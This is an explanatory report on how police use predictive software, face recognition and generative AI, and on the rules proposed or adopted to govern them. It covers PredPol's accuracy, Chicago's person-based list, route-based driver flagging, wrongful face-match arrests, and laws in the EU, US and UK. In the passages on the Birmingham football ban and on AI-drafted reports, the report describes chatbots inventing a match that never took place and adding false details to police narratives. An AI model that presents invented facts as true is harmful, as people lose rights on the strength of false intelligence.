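The news organisation The Markup obtained millions of PredPol's forecasts, which the company had left on an unsecured server. Its 2021 analysis covered 38 cities and counties and found that the neighbourhoods with the fewest predictions tended to be whiter and richer. PredPol replied that its forecasts used crimes that victims had reported. The Markup did not test accuracy in the 2021 analysis, because a correct forecast looks wrong if a patrol prevents the crime.

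Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu avoided this problem in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), also for The Markup. They examined 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018, all for places that officers had not patrolled in response. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%.

The low success rate of the Plainfield forecasts is hard to judge without a comparison. In the Los Angeles trial, which PredPol's supporters cite most, the software produced about 8,700 boxes on the days when officers used its maps, and 81 crimes happened inside them. At least 99% of the boxes therefore saw no target crime. Any forecast of burglary on one block during one shift will usually be wrong, because burglary on a given block is rare. A fair assessment of the Plainfield forecasts would require knowing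 how many crimes would have fallen inside an equal number of boxes from an ordinary crime map. The low rate still matters to officers, who could expect to find a predicted crime in fewer than one of every 200 boxes they visit, and to residents of those boxes, whom officers may treat with suspicion.

Cities gave several reasons for dropping the software. A Plainfield police captain told The Markup that his department had hardly used it. *LAPD pioneered predicting crime with data. Many police don't think it works* (Puente, Los Angeles Times, 2019) reported that Palo Alto found no value in it and Mountain View called its results mixed. The Los Angeles police ended their contract in April 2020, citing the pandemic's effect on their budget. A year earlier, their inspector general could not tell from the department's data whether the software reduced crime. The company, by then called Geolitica,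 closed at the end of 2023, and a competitor hired its engineers.

### Did cities skip testing because the product was cheap?

Plainfield paid $20,500 for its first year and $15,500 for its second, much less than an analyst's salary. At that price, a small city could try the product without much thought. But low prices cannot fully explain why departments adopted such software, since Police Chief Magazine's *Research in Brief* describes "expensive software options" and conference sessions full of police leaders looking for a "silver bullet". Departments that paid more were not obviously more careful, and enthusiasm seems to have mattered at least as much as price.

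Some cities tested predictive policing, but with weak designs. Atlanta tried PredPol in two zones in 2013, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*. Crime fell by 8% and 9% in those zones and rose elsewhere, so the department expanded the software to the whole city. Because the trial covered only two zones and did not assign them at random, the drop could have had many other causes. For instance, if Atlanta picked zones that had just had an unusually high-crime year, crime there would probably have fallen anyway.

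The accuracy of place forecasts is easy to check, so the critics' claim that checking is still hard is only partly true of them. A city needs only its old forecast boxes and its own crime reports. It can also choose some boxes for officers not to visit and, unlike a bail court, see what happens when nobody intervenes. Plainfield could have done in a few days the accuracy check that two journalists did five years later.

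Finding out whether the patrols reduce crime is much harder. Suppose a city has two burglaries or car thefts a day and switches the software on or off at random each day. If the software cuts these crimes by 7.4%, the city would need seven or eight years to have a good chance of detecting the reduction. A city of that size has to rely on trials elsewhere, and those trials gave little reason to expect a large benefit.

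### Chicago's list of people

In 2013, Chicago's police tried making forecasts about individuals. The first version of their Strategic Subject List named 426 people whom police had arrested with homicide victims or with the victims' associates. District commanders received the names with little guidance on how to use them. Some officers visited people on the list at home to warn them and offer help.

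In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot for RAND by matching people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that officers with an unsolved shooting used the list to find suspects. People were not put on the list at random, so some of the gap in arrests could reflect differences that the matching missed.

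Over the following year 405 people were murdered in Chicago, including three of the 426 people on the list. Their murder rate was nearly 50 times that of the whole city, so people on the list were in unusual danger. But more than 99% of them were not murdered, and even protecting all of them perfectly would have saved only three of the 405 victims.

Later versions scored about 400,000 people. The city's Office of Inspector General (2020) reported in *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* that police had stopped using the scores in November 2019. The office criticised unreliable scores, poor training and weak control over who could see the scores. It also objected that arrests could count against people who had not been convicted.

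Ease of integration explains little of what happened in Chicago. Researchers at a local university built the model specifically for the city, using its own records and federal money. The department had outside evaluators, but it kept the programme going for more than three years after RAND published its results. It had no tested plan for what officers should do about the people the model flagged.

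### Drivers whose routes look suspicious

*Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes how the US Border Patrol now forecasts which drivers may be smuggling. Cameras record number plates across much of the country, and an algorithm flags vehicles by their origin, destination and route. Driving on back roads, renting a car or making a short trip to the border region can attract attention. Agents review the pattern and may ask local police to stop the car. Officers then find a traffic offence to justify the stop, such as speeding or an air freshener that blocks the view, and question the driver.

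The local force has to integrate very little. In Texas, federal agents and sheriff's deputies traded tips in a WhatsApp group. Federal grants have paid for local license plate readers and overtime. The officer at the roadside gets a conclusion without the evidence behind it. Joel Babb, a Bexar County deputy, testified that he knew only that federal agents had "a lot of toys over there on the federal side".

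In 2022 Babb stopped Alek Schott, who had driven from Houston to a town about 80 miles from the border, stayed overnight for a business meeting and driven back. Deputies held him for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. Schott sued, and a federal jury found the county liable in September 2026. According to Putman (2026), *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*, the verdict rested on evidence that the stated traffic violation never happened and that the stop followed from a county policy or custom. The jury therefore did not have to decide how well the algorithm worked.

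The Border Patrol also uses financial records. *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation, identified Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams in Washington state and Texas. In May 2026 one team passed on a tip about Kyle William Olson, who was driving across Montana with marijuana from the licensed California farm where he works. A highway patrol officer stopped him for an obstructed number plate, and he faces charges of driving under the influence and possession with intent to distribute. He learned of the tip only because a federal document was in the evidence for his case. According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, the team's analyst had seen financial patterns that he associated with drugs and had checked Olson's criminal history. The agency would not say what financial data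 it uses or whether it gets warrants.

Nobody outside the agency, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows how accurate the flags are. One former agent told Tau and Burke that 85% of his stops in California turned up contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. After the search of Schott's car, Babb said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". None of these is a measured rate, and the 85% covers only the stops one agent chose to make, not everything the algorithm flagged.

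For 85% of its flags to be correct, the algorithm by itself would need a very low false-positive rate. Suppose 100 of every million drivers carry contraband, and the system flags half of them. If it also flags one in 1,000 innocent drivers, only about 5% of its flags are correct. To reach 85%, it could flag no more than about nine innocent drivers in the million.

Gaps in the data can also create suspicion. In *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2026) describes how an officer stopped Grace Knowles on a road trip because of her "suspicious travel patterns". No camera in New Orleans had recorded her car, so he thought she was lying about having been there until a museum pamphlet convinced him otherwise. The officer said he was from the FBI, and it is unclear whether the Border Patrol's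 programme was involved.

The Border Patrol spent about a decade building its system, but local police can now buy something similar. Stanley noticed in July 2025 that Flock Safety, a large seller of plate readers, was advertising software that alerts police to suspicious travel patterns. *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* (Greenwood, 2026) names one such feature, "Multi-State Insights". A department that already has the cameras would probably need little more than a login. Such software fits the critics' argument better than PredPol does, because a false flag leads to a roadside search of a particular person, and none of this reporting mentions a published accuracy test.

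As a basic test of the tips, police could compare how often they find contraband after a tip with how often they find it when they search drivers after ordinary traffic stops. But that requires reports that record the tip, which the programme discourages. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol tried to keep the plate readers out of police reports and court papers, and proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details about them. Babb's reports used the phrase "subsequent to prior knowledge", which hides where the tip came from.

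## Investigations of wrongful arrests and police use of off-the-shelf AI

Flagging drivers by their routes takes a network of cameras and usually a second agency. One police employee can set up, or just open, a face search program or a chatbot and act on the result the same day. Most of the evidence about these uses comes from individual cases that journalists, lawyers or inspectors uncovered, so it can show how errors happen but not how often.

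### How a face search works

Face recognition software turns each face into a long string of numbers. It then compares the string from the police's picture, called the probe image, with the string for every photograph in a database. According to POST, the UK Parliament's research office, the system lists the most similar images and an operator checks them. If the database has no photograph of the person in the probe image, the system can still list the closest matches, all of whom are the wrong person. Setting a minimum similarity score can leave the list empty in such cases, but it also excludes some of the right people in other searches.

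The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured this trade-off for the Cognitec software that UK forces use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and added their pictures to a database of about 180,000 police custody photographs. With no threshold, the right photograph came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches with the volunteer's own photograph left out of the database, so any match was false. The table converts the report's rates into counts.

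| Threshold | Right person found, per 1,000 searches for someone on file | Right person missed | Searches with a false match, per 1,000 for someone not on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 2 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds eight more of the right people and causes 299 more searches to return only innocent people.

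Real searches are harder than the test. The volunteers' photographs were sharp, while an image from a shop camera may be blurred, which can lower the score of a correct match. The real database also holds about 19 million photographs, roughly a hundred times as many as the test, so a search is more likely to find a lookalike. If every photograph had the same independent chance of a false match, the rate of 2 in 1,000 at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 190 in 1,000. This estimate is rough because false matches cluster among certain faces.

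The rate of false matches also varied by group. At a threshold of 0.80, the laboratory found false matches in 9.9% of searches for Black women, 5.3% for Asian men, 3.0% for Asian women, 0.4% for Black men, 0.1% for white women and none for white men. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so their figure is imprecise, but the gap between Black women and Black men is too large to be due to chance. At a threshold of 0.90, there were no false matches in any group, and the software found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers.

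The people at risk from a false match are those with a custody photograph on file, usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the probe image. The laboratory estimated who would wrongly be ranked as the top match if probe images had the same mix of people as police arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would be 27% of those wrongly ranked top, although they made up about 7% of the arrests used in the calculation. White men would be 29%, compared with 69% of the arrests.

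### Seven dollars a month in Oregon

The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was the first police agency known to use Amazon's Rekognition. *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police*, a 2019 Washington Post report carried by the Daily Herald, describes how Chris Adzima, a former eBay programmer at the sheriff's office, got it running in less than three weeks in 2017. Uploading more than 300,000 jail photographs cost about $700, and the searches then cost about $7 a month, or about eight cents each at more than 1,000 searches a year.

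Adzima built a website that deputies could use from their patrol cars. He made it return five faces every time, because deputies who got no results wondered whether they had done something wrong. He left out the confidence scores, although Amazon advised police in its guidelines to rely only on matches with 99% confidence. A deputy searching for someone who had never been in the county jail would therefore see five wrong people, with nothing on the screen to show that the matches were weak. Deputies could also search with an artist's sketch.

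Their training was an emailed copy of the policy and a short slide presentation, which warned them to be careful. One slide showed that a search for O.J. Simpson had returned a white man with a beard. Mary Bruington, who ran the county's public defender's office, worried that the low price and ease of use could tempt police to experiment with a system they did not fully understand.

Deputies called the facial recognition tool a great success. One detective said it had helped in about 75% of his several dozen searches, and officials credited it with dozens of arrests. In one case it identified a woman suspected of taking an $11.99 tank of welding gas. A department spokesman told POLICE Magazine that the office confirmed every match by another method (*ACLU Demands Amazon Stop Providing Facial Recognition Tool to Law Enforcement*, 2018). As of the 2019 report, neither deputies nor public defenders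 knew of a legal challenge to an arrest over a mistaken match.

That record is hard to assess, because deputies did not have to mention a face search in their arrest reports. A public records request found only nine reports that did. A defendant who doesn't know about the search has no reason to challenge it. Amazon stopped offering Rekognition's face matching to police in June 2020, and later made the halt indefinite.

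No known wrongful arrest resulted from Washington County's use of the system, so the case is weak evidence of harm. It is better evidence that easy integration can let a department make risky design choices without outside review. One programmer completed the integration in three weeks, and nobody needed to ask the vendor, a court or an outside expert whether hiding the scores was wise.

### Free trials of Clearview AI

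Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites and let police search them through an app, which they could use without a programmer. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in January 2020 that the company's most effective sales technique was a 30-day free trial for individual officers, who then urged their departments to buy the app. BuzzFeed News, which obtained usage data, reported in 2021 that more than 7,000 people at about 1,800 publicly funded agencies had used or tried it by early 2020, some without their bosses' knowledge. A number of agencies first denied using it, then checked and found that employees had.

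Clearview's emails encouraged new users to experiment, and in one the company told an officer in Green Bay, Wisconsin, to try searching for friends, relatives or celebrities. Clearview had not yet submitted its algorithm to the US government's public testing programme. It did so in 2021, and the algorithm performed very well. That result supports the company's claims about its technology, but thousands of officers had already used the app by then, and the test did not cover what officers do with a match.

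The benefits could also be large. Indiana's state police told Hill that they had solved a shooting within 20 minutes of trying the app. A bystander had filmed the gunman, who had no driving licence and no adult arrest record, so a search of government photographs would have missed him. The app found him in a social media video with his name in the caption.

### People arrested after a match

Robert Williams was the first person in the United States publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested because of a face match. Detroit police arrested him outside his home in January 2020, in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. State police had matched a grainy image from the shop's camera to his old driving licence photograph. Detectives then showed a set of photographs including his to a security contractor, who picked him although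 she had only watched the video of the theft.

A line-up after a face search is a much weaker check than it appears. The software searches a huge number of people for whoever looks most like the person in the image. A witness who then sees that match beside five less similar people may well choose the lookalike because of the same resemblance.

The same thing happened in New York in 2025. Police were looking for a man who had exposed himself to a woman in Manhattan, and a face search returned several candidates, including Trevis Williams. The woman picked Williams from a photo line-up, although she had described a man about eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter than him, and his phone's location data showed he was miles away. The face search report included a warning that the match was not enough to justify an arrest. Police held Williams for more than two days, and prosecutors dropped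 the case in July. The New York police have had a specialist face recognition unit since 2011, so an untrained officer's easy access to the technology can't explain the mistake.

Angela Lipps's case fits the critics' argument better. Officers arrested her in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a city she said she had never visited. According to press reports from March 2026, police in neighbouring West Fargo had run an image of the suspect through Clearview AI and passed her name on, and a Fargo detective decided from her photographs that she looked like the woman at the bank. She was in jail until Christmas Eve, when prosecutors dropped the charges after her lawyer produced bank records showing she had been in Tennessee. Fargo's police chief said senior officers had not known about West Fargo's software and would not have allowed its use. Even in this case, a phone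 call to her bank months earlier would probably have prevented the harm.

*Facial Recognition and Wrongful Arrest*, a blog post by rawveg, describes police in Britain arriving at the door of Alvi Choudhury, who was 26. The Guardian reported in February 2026 that Thames Valley Police had arrested him in Southampton over a burglary in Milton Keynes, where he had never been, and held him for nearly ten hours. He thought the man in the footage looked about ten years younger. Police had his photograph on file from an earlier arrest that had led to no charge. The force apologised for his distress but said officers had made their own visual assessment after the software's match, which is the human check that forces usually cite as the safeguard.

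The tools in these four cases ranged from a neighbour's subscription to a national system with trained operators. In every case, the police gave too much weight to a resemblance and too little to facts that were easy to obtain, such as height, location or bank records. In January 2025, the Washington Post reported a similar pattern in 15 US police departments, which had arrested people identified by face searches without other evidence connecting them to the crime. The newspaper knew of at least eight wrongful arrests.

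Some critics would object to police use of face recognition even with better checks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the technology is too dangerous in police hands even if it is fully accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*).

### How UK police chose their threshold

Any UK police force can search the Police National Database for a face, and forces run about 25,000 such searches a month in total, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The department says a trained operator reviews the candidate images, an investigating officer reviews any match, and both must look for other evidence before acting.

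In September 2024 police chiefs learned from a National Physical Laboratory review that their facial recognition software produced more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a December 2025 investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reports from internal documents that the National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold for a match to a level that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change a month after making it.

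Whether the forces were right depends on the 42 of every 100 searches that went from returning some candidates to returning none. If most of those searches had previously returned only wrong people, the higher threshold saved officers work and protected the public. In the laboratory's test, even a threshold of 0.90 lost only about 8% of correct matches. But blurred police images may produce lower scores, so some of the lost leads were probably real. The council could have checked by counting how many old searches that led to a confirmed identification would still have returned the right person at the higher threshold. Nothing in the documents Wilding and Boffey describe suggests that it did.

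The Home Office and the council refused to say which threshold the police use, but the Home Office says that, at the police's setting, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches for people on file. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are clear.

Outsiders had little chance to object. The data protection regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, more than a year after police chiefs did. Home Office tests had shown more false positives for women as early as 2022. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025), which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, said police had deployed the tool without adequate safeguards. It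 knew of no harm to any individual, but attributed this more to luck than to design. Forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, two months before police arrested Choudhury.

The government bought the software centrally and trained its users, so this was not easy integration in the usual sense. But central control meant that changing one setting could alter the risk for people across the country, and changing it back could undo that. Central control would make a correction just as easy. The Home Office has bought a replacement that it says can run without significant differences between groups.

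### What the inspectors found

The Home Office also asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to examine how forces use these searches, and the inspectorate reported on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes the inspectorate's finding that some investigators did not know that results were "intelligence rather than evidence" and needed further enquiries before anyone took action. Others knew but did not always look for enough supporting evidence. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action.

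The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some users had uploaded blurred images or images containing several faces. Forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so people who should not be in the database could be falsely matched. The report said the law had not kept up with the technology. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, adds that police did not always log their searches. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the data regulator had found similar weaknesses in August, when its audits of five forces showed lower compliance for searches of recorded images than for live cameras.

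These findings weaken the Home Office's main defence, that trained people check every result. Pete Fussey, a former police adviser on face recognition, said the report gave examples of investigators accepting the computer's suggestions without question. The findings do not show that such failures are common. The inspectorate had itself urged forces in 2025 to make fuller use of face searches, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports. Ben Russell, who leads on the subject for the police chiefs, welcomed the inspectorate's recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities".

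### Successes, and the missing denominator

Police have had successes with facial recognition. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifying someone took about 14 days without a face search and typically minutes with one. South Wales officers used facial recognition on footage from a bus and other cameras to arrest Craig Walters within 48 hours of his attack on a woman he had followed off the bus. He received a life sentence in 2021. A slower identification might have given him time to attack someone else.

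Weighing such cases against the wrongful arrests requires knowing how many searches led to the right person, the wrong person or nobody. UK forces ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. A possible match may be anyone who scored above the threshold, so the 74% is a poor measure of success. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* provides a better one, finding that 81 of 4,006 searches in 2023–24, or 2%, gave a positive match.

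If that rate held across the UK, last year's searches would have produced about 5,900 identifications. That fits the claim in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that face recognition helps catch thousands of dangerous criminals a year, although the claim may also include live cameras. It would also mean that the great majority of searches that returned a face did not lead to an identification, so officers have to reject far more candidates than they accept.

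If ten of those 5,900 people were innocent, one identification in 590 would be wrong, but nobody knows the true number. The rate would also need to be compared with that of eyewitnesses, because a detective who can't search for a face may rely on a witness, and witnesses also identify the wrong people. Known cases undercount the errors, because a wrongly accused person needs both an alibi and some way of learning about the search to show that it was wrong. Poor records also hide successful searches.

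The same results can also look very different depending on the denominator. Police in Western Australia scanned 1.38 million faces with live cameras over five months, made 122 arrests and recorded nine incorrect alerts. That is about one incorrect alert for every 153,000 scans, or one for every 14 arrests. An officer who receives an alert needs to know what share of alerts are wrong. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

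### A football match that never happened

False information from a general-purpose chatbot has also ended up in police intelligence. In October 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a November match at Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force's intelligence report cited trouble at a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

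Chief Constable Craig Guildford told members of Parliament that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a web search. In January 2026 he corrected this, saying the error came from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that Microsoft also builds into its office software. Someone had put Copilot's answer into the report, and nobody had checked whether the match took place, though checking a list of fixtures would have taken a minute. The supporters affected could not attend and had no way to see the intelligence against them.

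A review by the chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke, found several inaccuracies besides the match Copilot invented, including exaggerated accounts of violence around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam. He concluded that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already favoured. The Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he retired that month. The force might well have recommended the ban without the invented match, but a chatbot can supply a plausible detail on request, which is particularly dangerous when people have already made up their minds. The chief constable also could not supervise this use of AI because he did not know about it.

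Officers can also ask a chatbot to write their account of an event they witnessed. In November 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, noted that body camera footage showed an immigration agent giving ChatGPT one brief sentence and some images and asking it to write the narrative for a use-of-force report. Anything in such a narrative that goes beyond the sentence and the images is a guess, which a court may later treat as the agent's own memory.

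### Police reports drafted by AI

Specialised products give the language model more information. Draft One, which the body camera company Axon launched in 2024, turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report. The officer has to fill in blanks, correct the text and sign it. A department that uses Axon's cameras already has its recordings in Axon's system, so integration takes little work.

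Report-writing software appeals to police because it could save them time. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, reported an 82% cut in report-writing time. Ian Adams and colleagues (2024) tested the claim more rigorously in *No Man's Hand*, a randomised trial with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire, and found no time saving. Correcting the draft may use up the time saved on typing, or the saving may depend on the department and the length of its reports. Newer models could do better, and a department can easily check by timing its officers with and without the software.

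Errors in AI-drafted police reports range from obvious to hard to spot. In Heber City, Utah, the film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background, and the draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, which any reader would catch. In the Seattle area, prosecutors told police in 2024 that they would not accept reports written with AI, and mentioned one that named an officer who had not been at the scene. The officer who signs a report might miss a mistake like that, and a defence lawyer would have trouble finding it.

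Calculating how often officers miss errors in AI-drafted police reports requires comparing the first draft with the signed report and the recording. Axon designed Draft One, its report-writing tool, not to keep the first draft. One of its managers said that storing it would create more disclosure problems for police and prosecutors.

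## Requirements before deployment and how they have worked

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 524, has required police who draft a report with AI to disclose it and to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report. This makes it possible to compare the first draft with the final report, which Axon's design prevents, but the law does not require departments to test the software before officers use it. Critics of easy integration have proposed many stronger requirements, and governments have adopted some.

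| Requirement | What the deployer must do | Failure it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell the public, or the person affected, about the tool | Nobody can challenge a tool they don't know about |
| Impact assessment | Write down the purpose, data, risks and safeguards | The agency never considered who could be hurt |
| Local validation | Compare scores with outcomes in its own records | The tool predicts badly in that place |
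| Expert sign-off | Get approval from a qualified person who did not build the tool | Buyers or builders overlook a mistake |
| Proof of benefit | Show that decisions improve when officials use the tool | An accurate score helps nobody |
| Approval by a regulator | Wait until an outside body accepts the evidence | The agency judges its own work |
| Prohibition | Do without the tool | No test could make the use acceptable |

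### Who proposes what

*Demand Limits on Police AI*, a campaign by the British civil liberties group Liberty, includes most of these steps. Liberty wants the UK government to make independent testing compulsory before police use any AI system on communities, to ban systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory, and to create a regulator with the power to enforce these rules. Every AI-assisted decision would have a named person responsible for it and a record that an auditor could trace. Anyone affected would have a right to know about the decision and challenge it.

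A ban on discriminatory systems needs a definition of discrimination. COMPAS passed Northpointe's test and failed ProPublica's, and an imperfect tool generally can't pass both when base rates differ between groups. The ban could cover nearly every risk score or very few, depending on the definition.

For US courts, the most detailed list is the Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, from 2019. The Partnership is a coalition of companies, research laboratories and civil society groups. It sets ten minimum requirements:

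- The tool: its training data must measure what it claims to predict, its developers must measure and reduce bias, and it must give separate predictions for separate events, such as missed court and rearrest.
- Its users: they must be able to understand each prediction, see how uncertain it is, and attend training on the tool's limits.
- Its governance: policymakers must set thresholds to match public goals, researchers must have access to the design and data, defendants must be able to check and contest their scores, and each jurisdiction must publish regular independent audits.

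The requirement about uncertainty would change what a judge reads. A label of "high risk" might stand for a 60% chance of reoffending, but the developers may be confident only that the true figure lies between 30% and 90%. A judge who sees only the label can't tell whether the range is that wide or as narrow as 55% to 65%.

The Partnership believed that no existing tool would meet properly set standards on all ten points. Training data that measured crime instead of arrests would require major new data collection. Applied strictly, the Partnership's "minimum" would therefore have stopped courts from using any tool in decisions to detain people. That is one of the two options it offers, and the other is to improve the tools. It also says that a score might reasonably trigger automatic release, but should never trigger automatic detention without a prompt individual hearing.

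Wang and colleagues reverse the usual burden of proof. They would treat a tool that makes decisions by predicting people's futures as illegitimate until its developer explains how it avoids the seven flaws they identified. Campaigners can use their rubric of 27 questions to challenge a tool, and agencies can use it before adopting one, but someone still has to judge whether the answers are good enough.

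Ben Green would give that job to the public and its representatives. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on a person to supervise an algorithm. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty tools look acceptable. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and adopt it only after democratic review and approval. The research on judges who overrule scores supports his doubts about oversight. But a public meeting is a poor way to find a wrong number in a scoring table, though it is a good place to debate a threshold.

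Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposes a specialist regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. The new agency would classify algorithms by their complexity and potential for harm, and keep some off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective. One weakness of the comparison is that a medicine usually works in much the same way in two hospitals, while the PSA's effect differed between places. It increased release in Utah but had no overall effect on release in Dane County, so a regulator could not have described both results in a single national approval.

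Some groups think no evidence would justify deployment. The Partnership cites a statement by 115 civil rights and technology organisations that courts should base pretrial detention on evidentiary hearings, not on machine-learning predictions.

### What the rules required by December 2026

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban does not cover forecasts of places, or tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts about a criminal activity. A program like PredPol would therefore be legal, while Chicago's list of people would be closer to what the Act bans. The Act also prohibits building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet,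 which is how Clearview AI built its database.

Under European Union law, tools that may lawfully be used to predict individual offending count as "high-risk". Their providers will have to manage risks, check data quality, keep logs and allow for human oversight, and public bodies will have to assess the effect on people's rights before using them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A police force that installs a tool in November 2027 could run it for almost three years without meeting the duties, which gives forces a reason to install tools before the deadline.

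In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that this category includes crime forecasts, face matching, tracking of vehicles in public places, and risk assessments for bail, sentencing and parole. A tool stays in the category even if a human reviews its output.

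Before using such a tool, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help to develop the tool must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. An agency without access to the code must test the tool another way, such as by sending it queries and studying the outputs. Afterwards, the agency must monitor the tool, train its operators and, where appropriate, offer appeals. Since 3 April 2026, agencies have had to stop using any high-impact tool that does not comply.

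These rules bind only federal executive agencies. They do not cover county judges or local police, who make most of the decisions described so far.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has a similar limit. It requires federal departments to complete and publish an impact assessment before an automated decision system goes live, but it covers administrative decisions such as visas and benefits, so it does not apply to bail courts.

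The simplest tools may be exempt from some of these rules. The AI Act does not apply to software that only follows rules written by people, and lawyers could dispute whether that includes a fixed points table such as the PSA. OMB's rules contain a similar exclusion, although under them no system is too simple to count as AI.

US states and cities have filled some of the gap:

- Idaho has required since 2019 that pretrial risk tools be open to public inspection, and vendors cannot refuse by claiming a trade secret.
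- California requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years and publish the results.
- Washington State requires public agencies to test face recognition in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal effects.
- Virginia has required since 2025 that a person, not an AI tool, make decisions about bail and sentencing.
- Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020.
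- Detroit's police agreed in 2024, when they settled Robert Williams's lawsuit, not to arrest anyone on the strength of a face match alone or of a photo line-up that directly follows one.

Detroit's rule is unusually well targeted because it blocks the exact sequence of events that led to Williams's arrest. California's rule is broader but may not affect what happens in court. In 2024, several years after the validation requirement took effect, Tuolumne County's posted matrix still contained success rates from other places.

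AI companies set limits too. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personal traits, much as EU law does. They also prohibit automating high-stakes law enforcement decisions without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 prohibits using its models to decide on parole or sentencing. In 2024, Microsoft barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition. These terms can stop a large contract, but a company may not notice one officer typing a question into an ordinary account. The terms also contain little about testing a permitted use in the place where it will be deployed.

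### New York City's audit law

The best-studied requirement of this kind is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring and which the city began to enforce in July 2023. Commissioner Mayuga (2025), whose department enforces the law, told the city council that employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The auditor must be independent, and DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that employers must post the results and notify candidates.

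The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 24% of women and 30% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. The ratio for Black defendants on release recommendations would have been 0.78 under New York's old bail tool and almost exactly 1 under its replacement. The audit can therefore reveal a real disparity, but it doesn't test whether the tool predicts anything, so software that chose applicants at random would pass easily. The law also doesn't specify what must happen if an audit finds bias, according to Pivot Point Security (2026).

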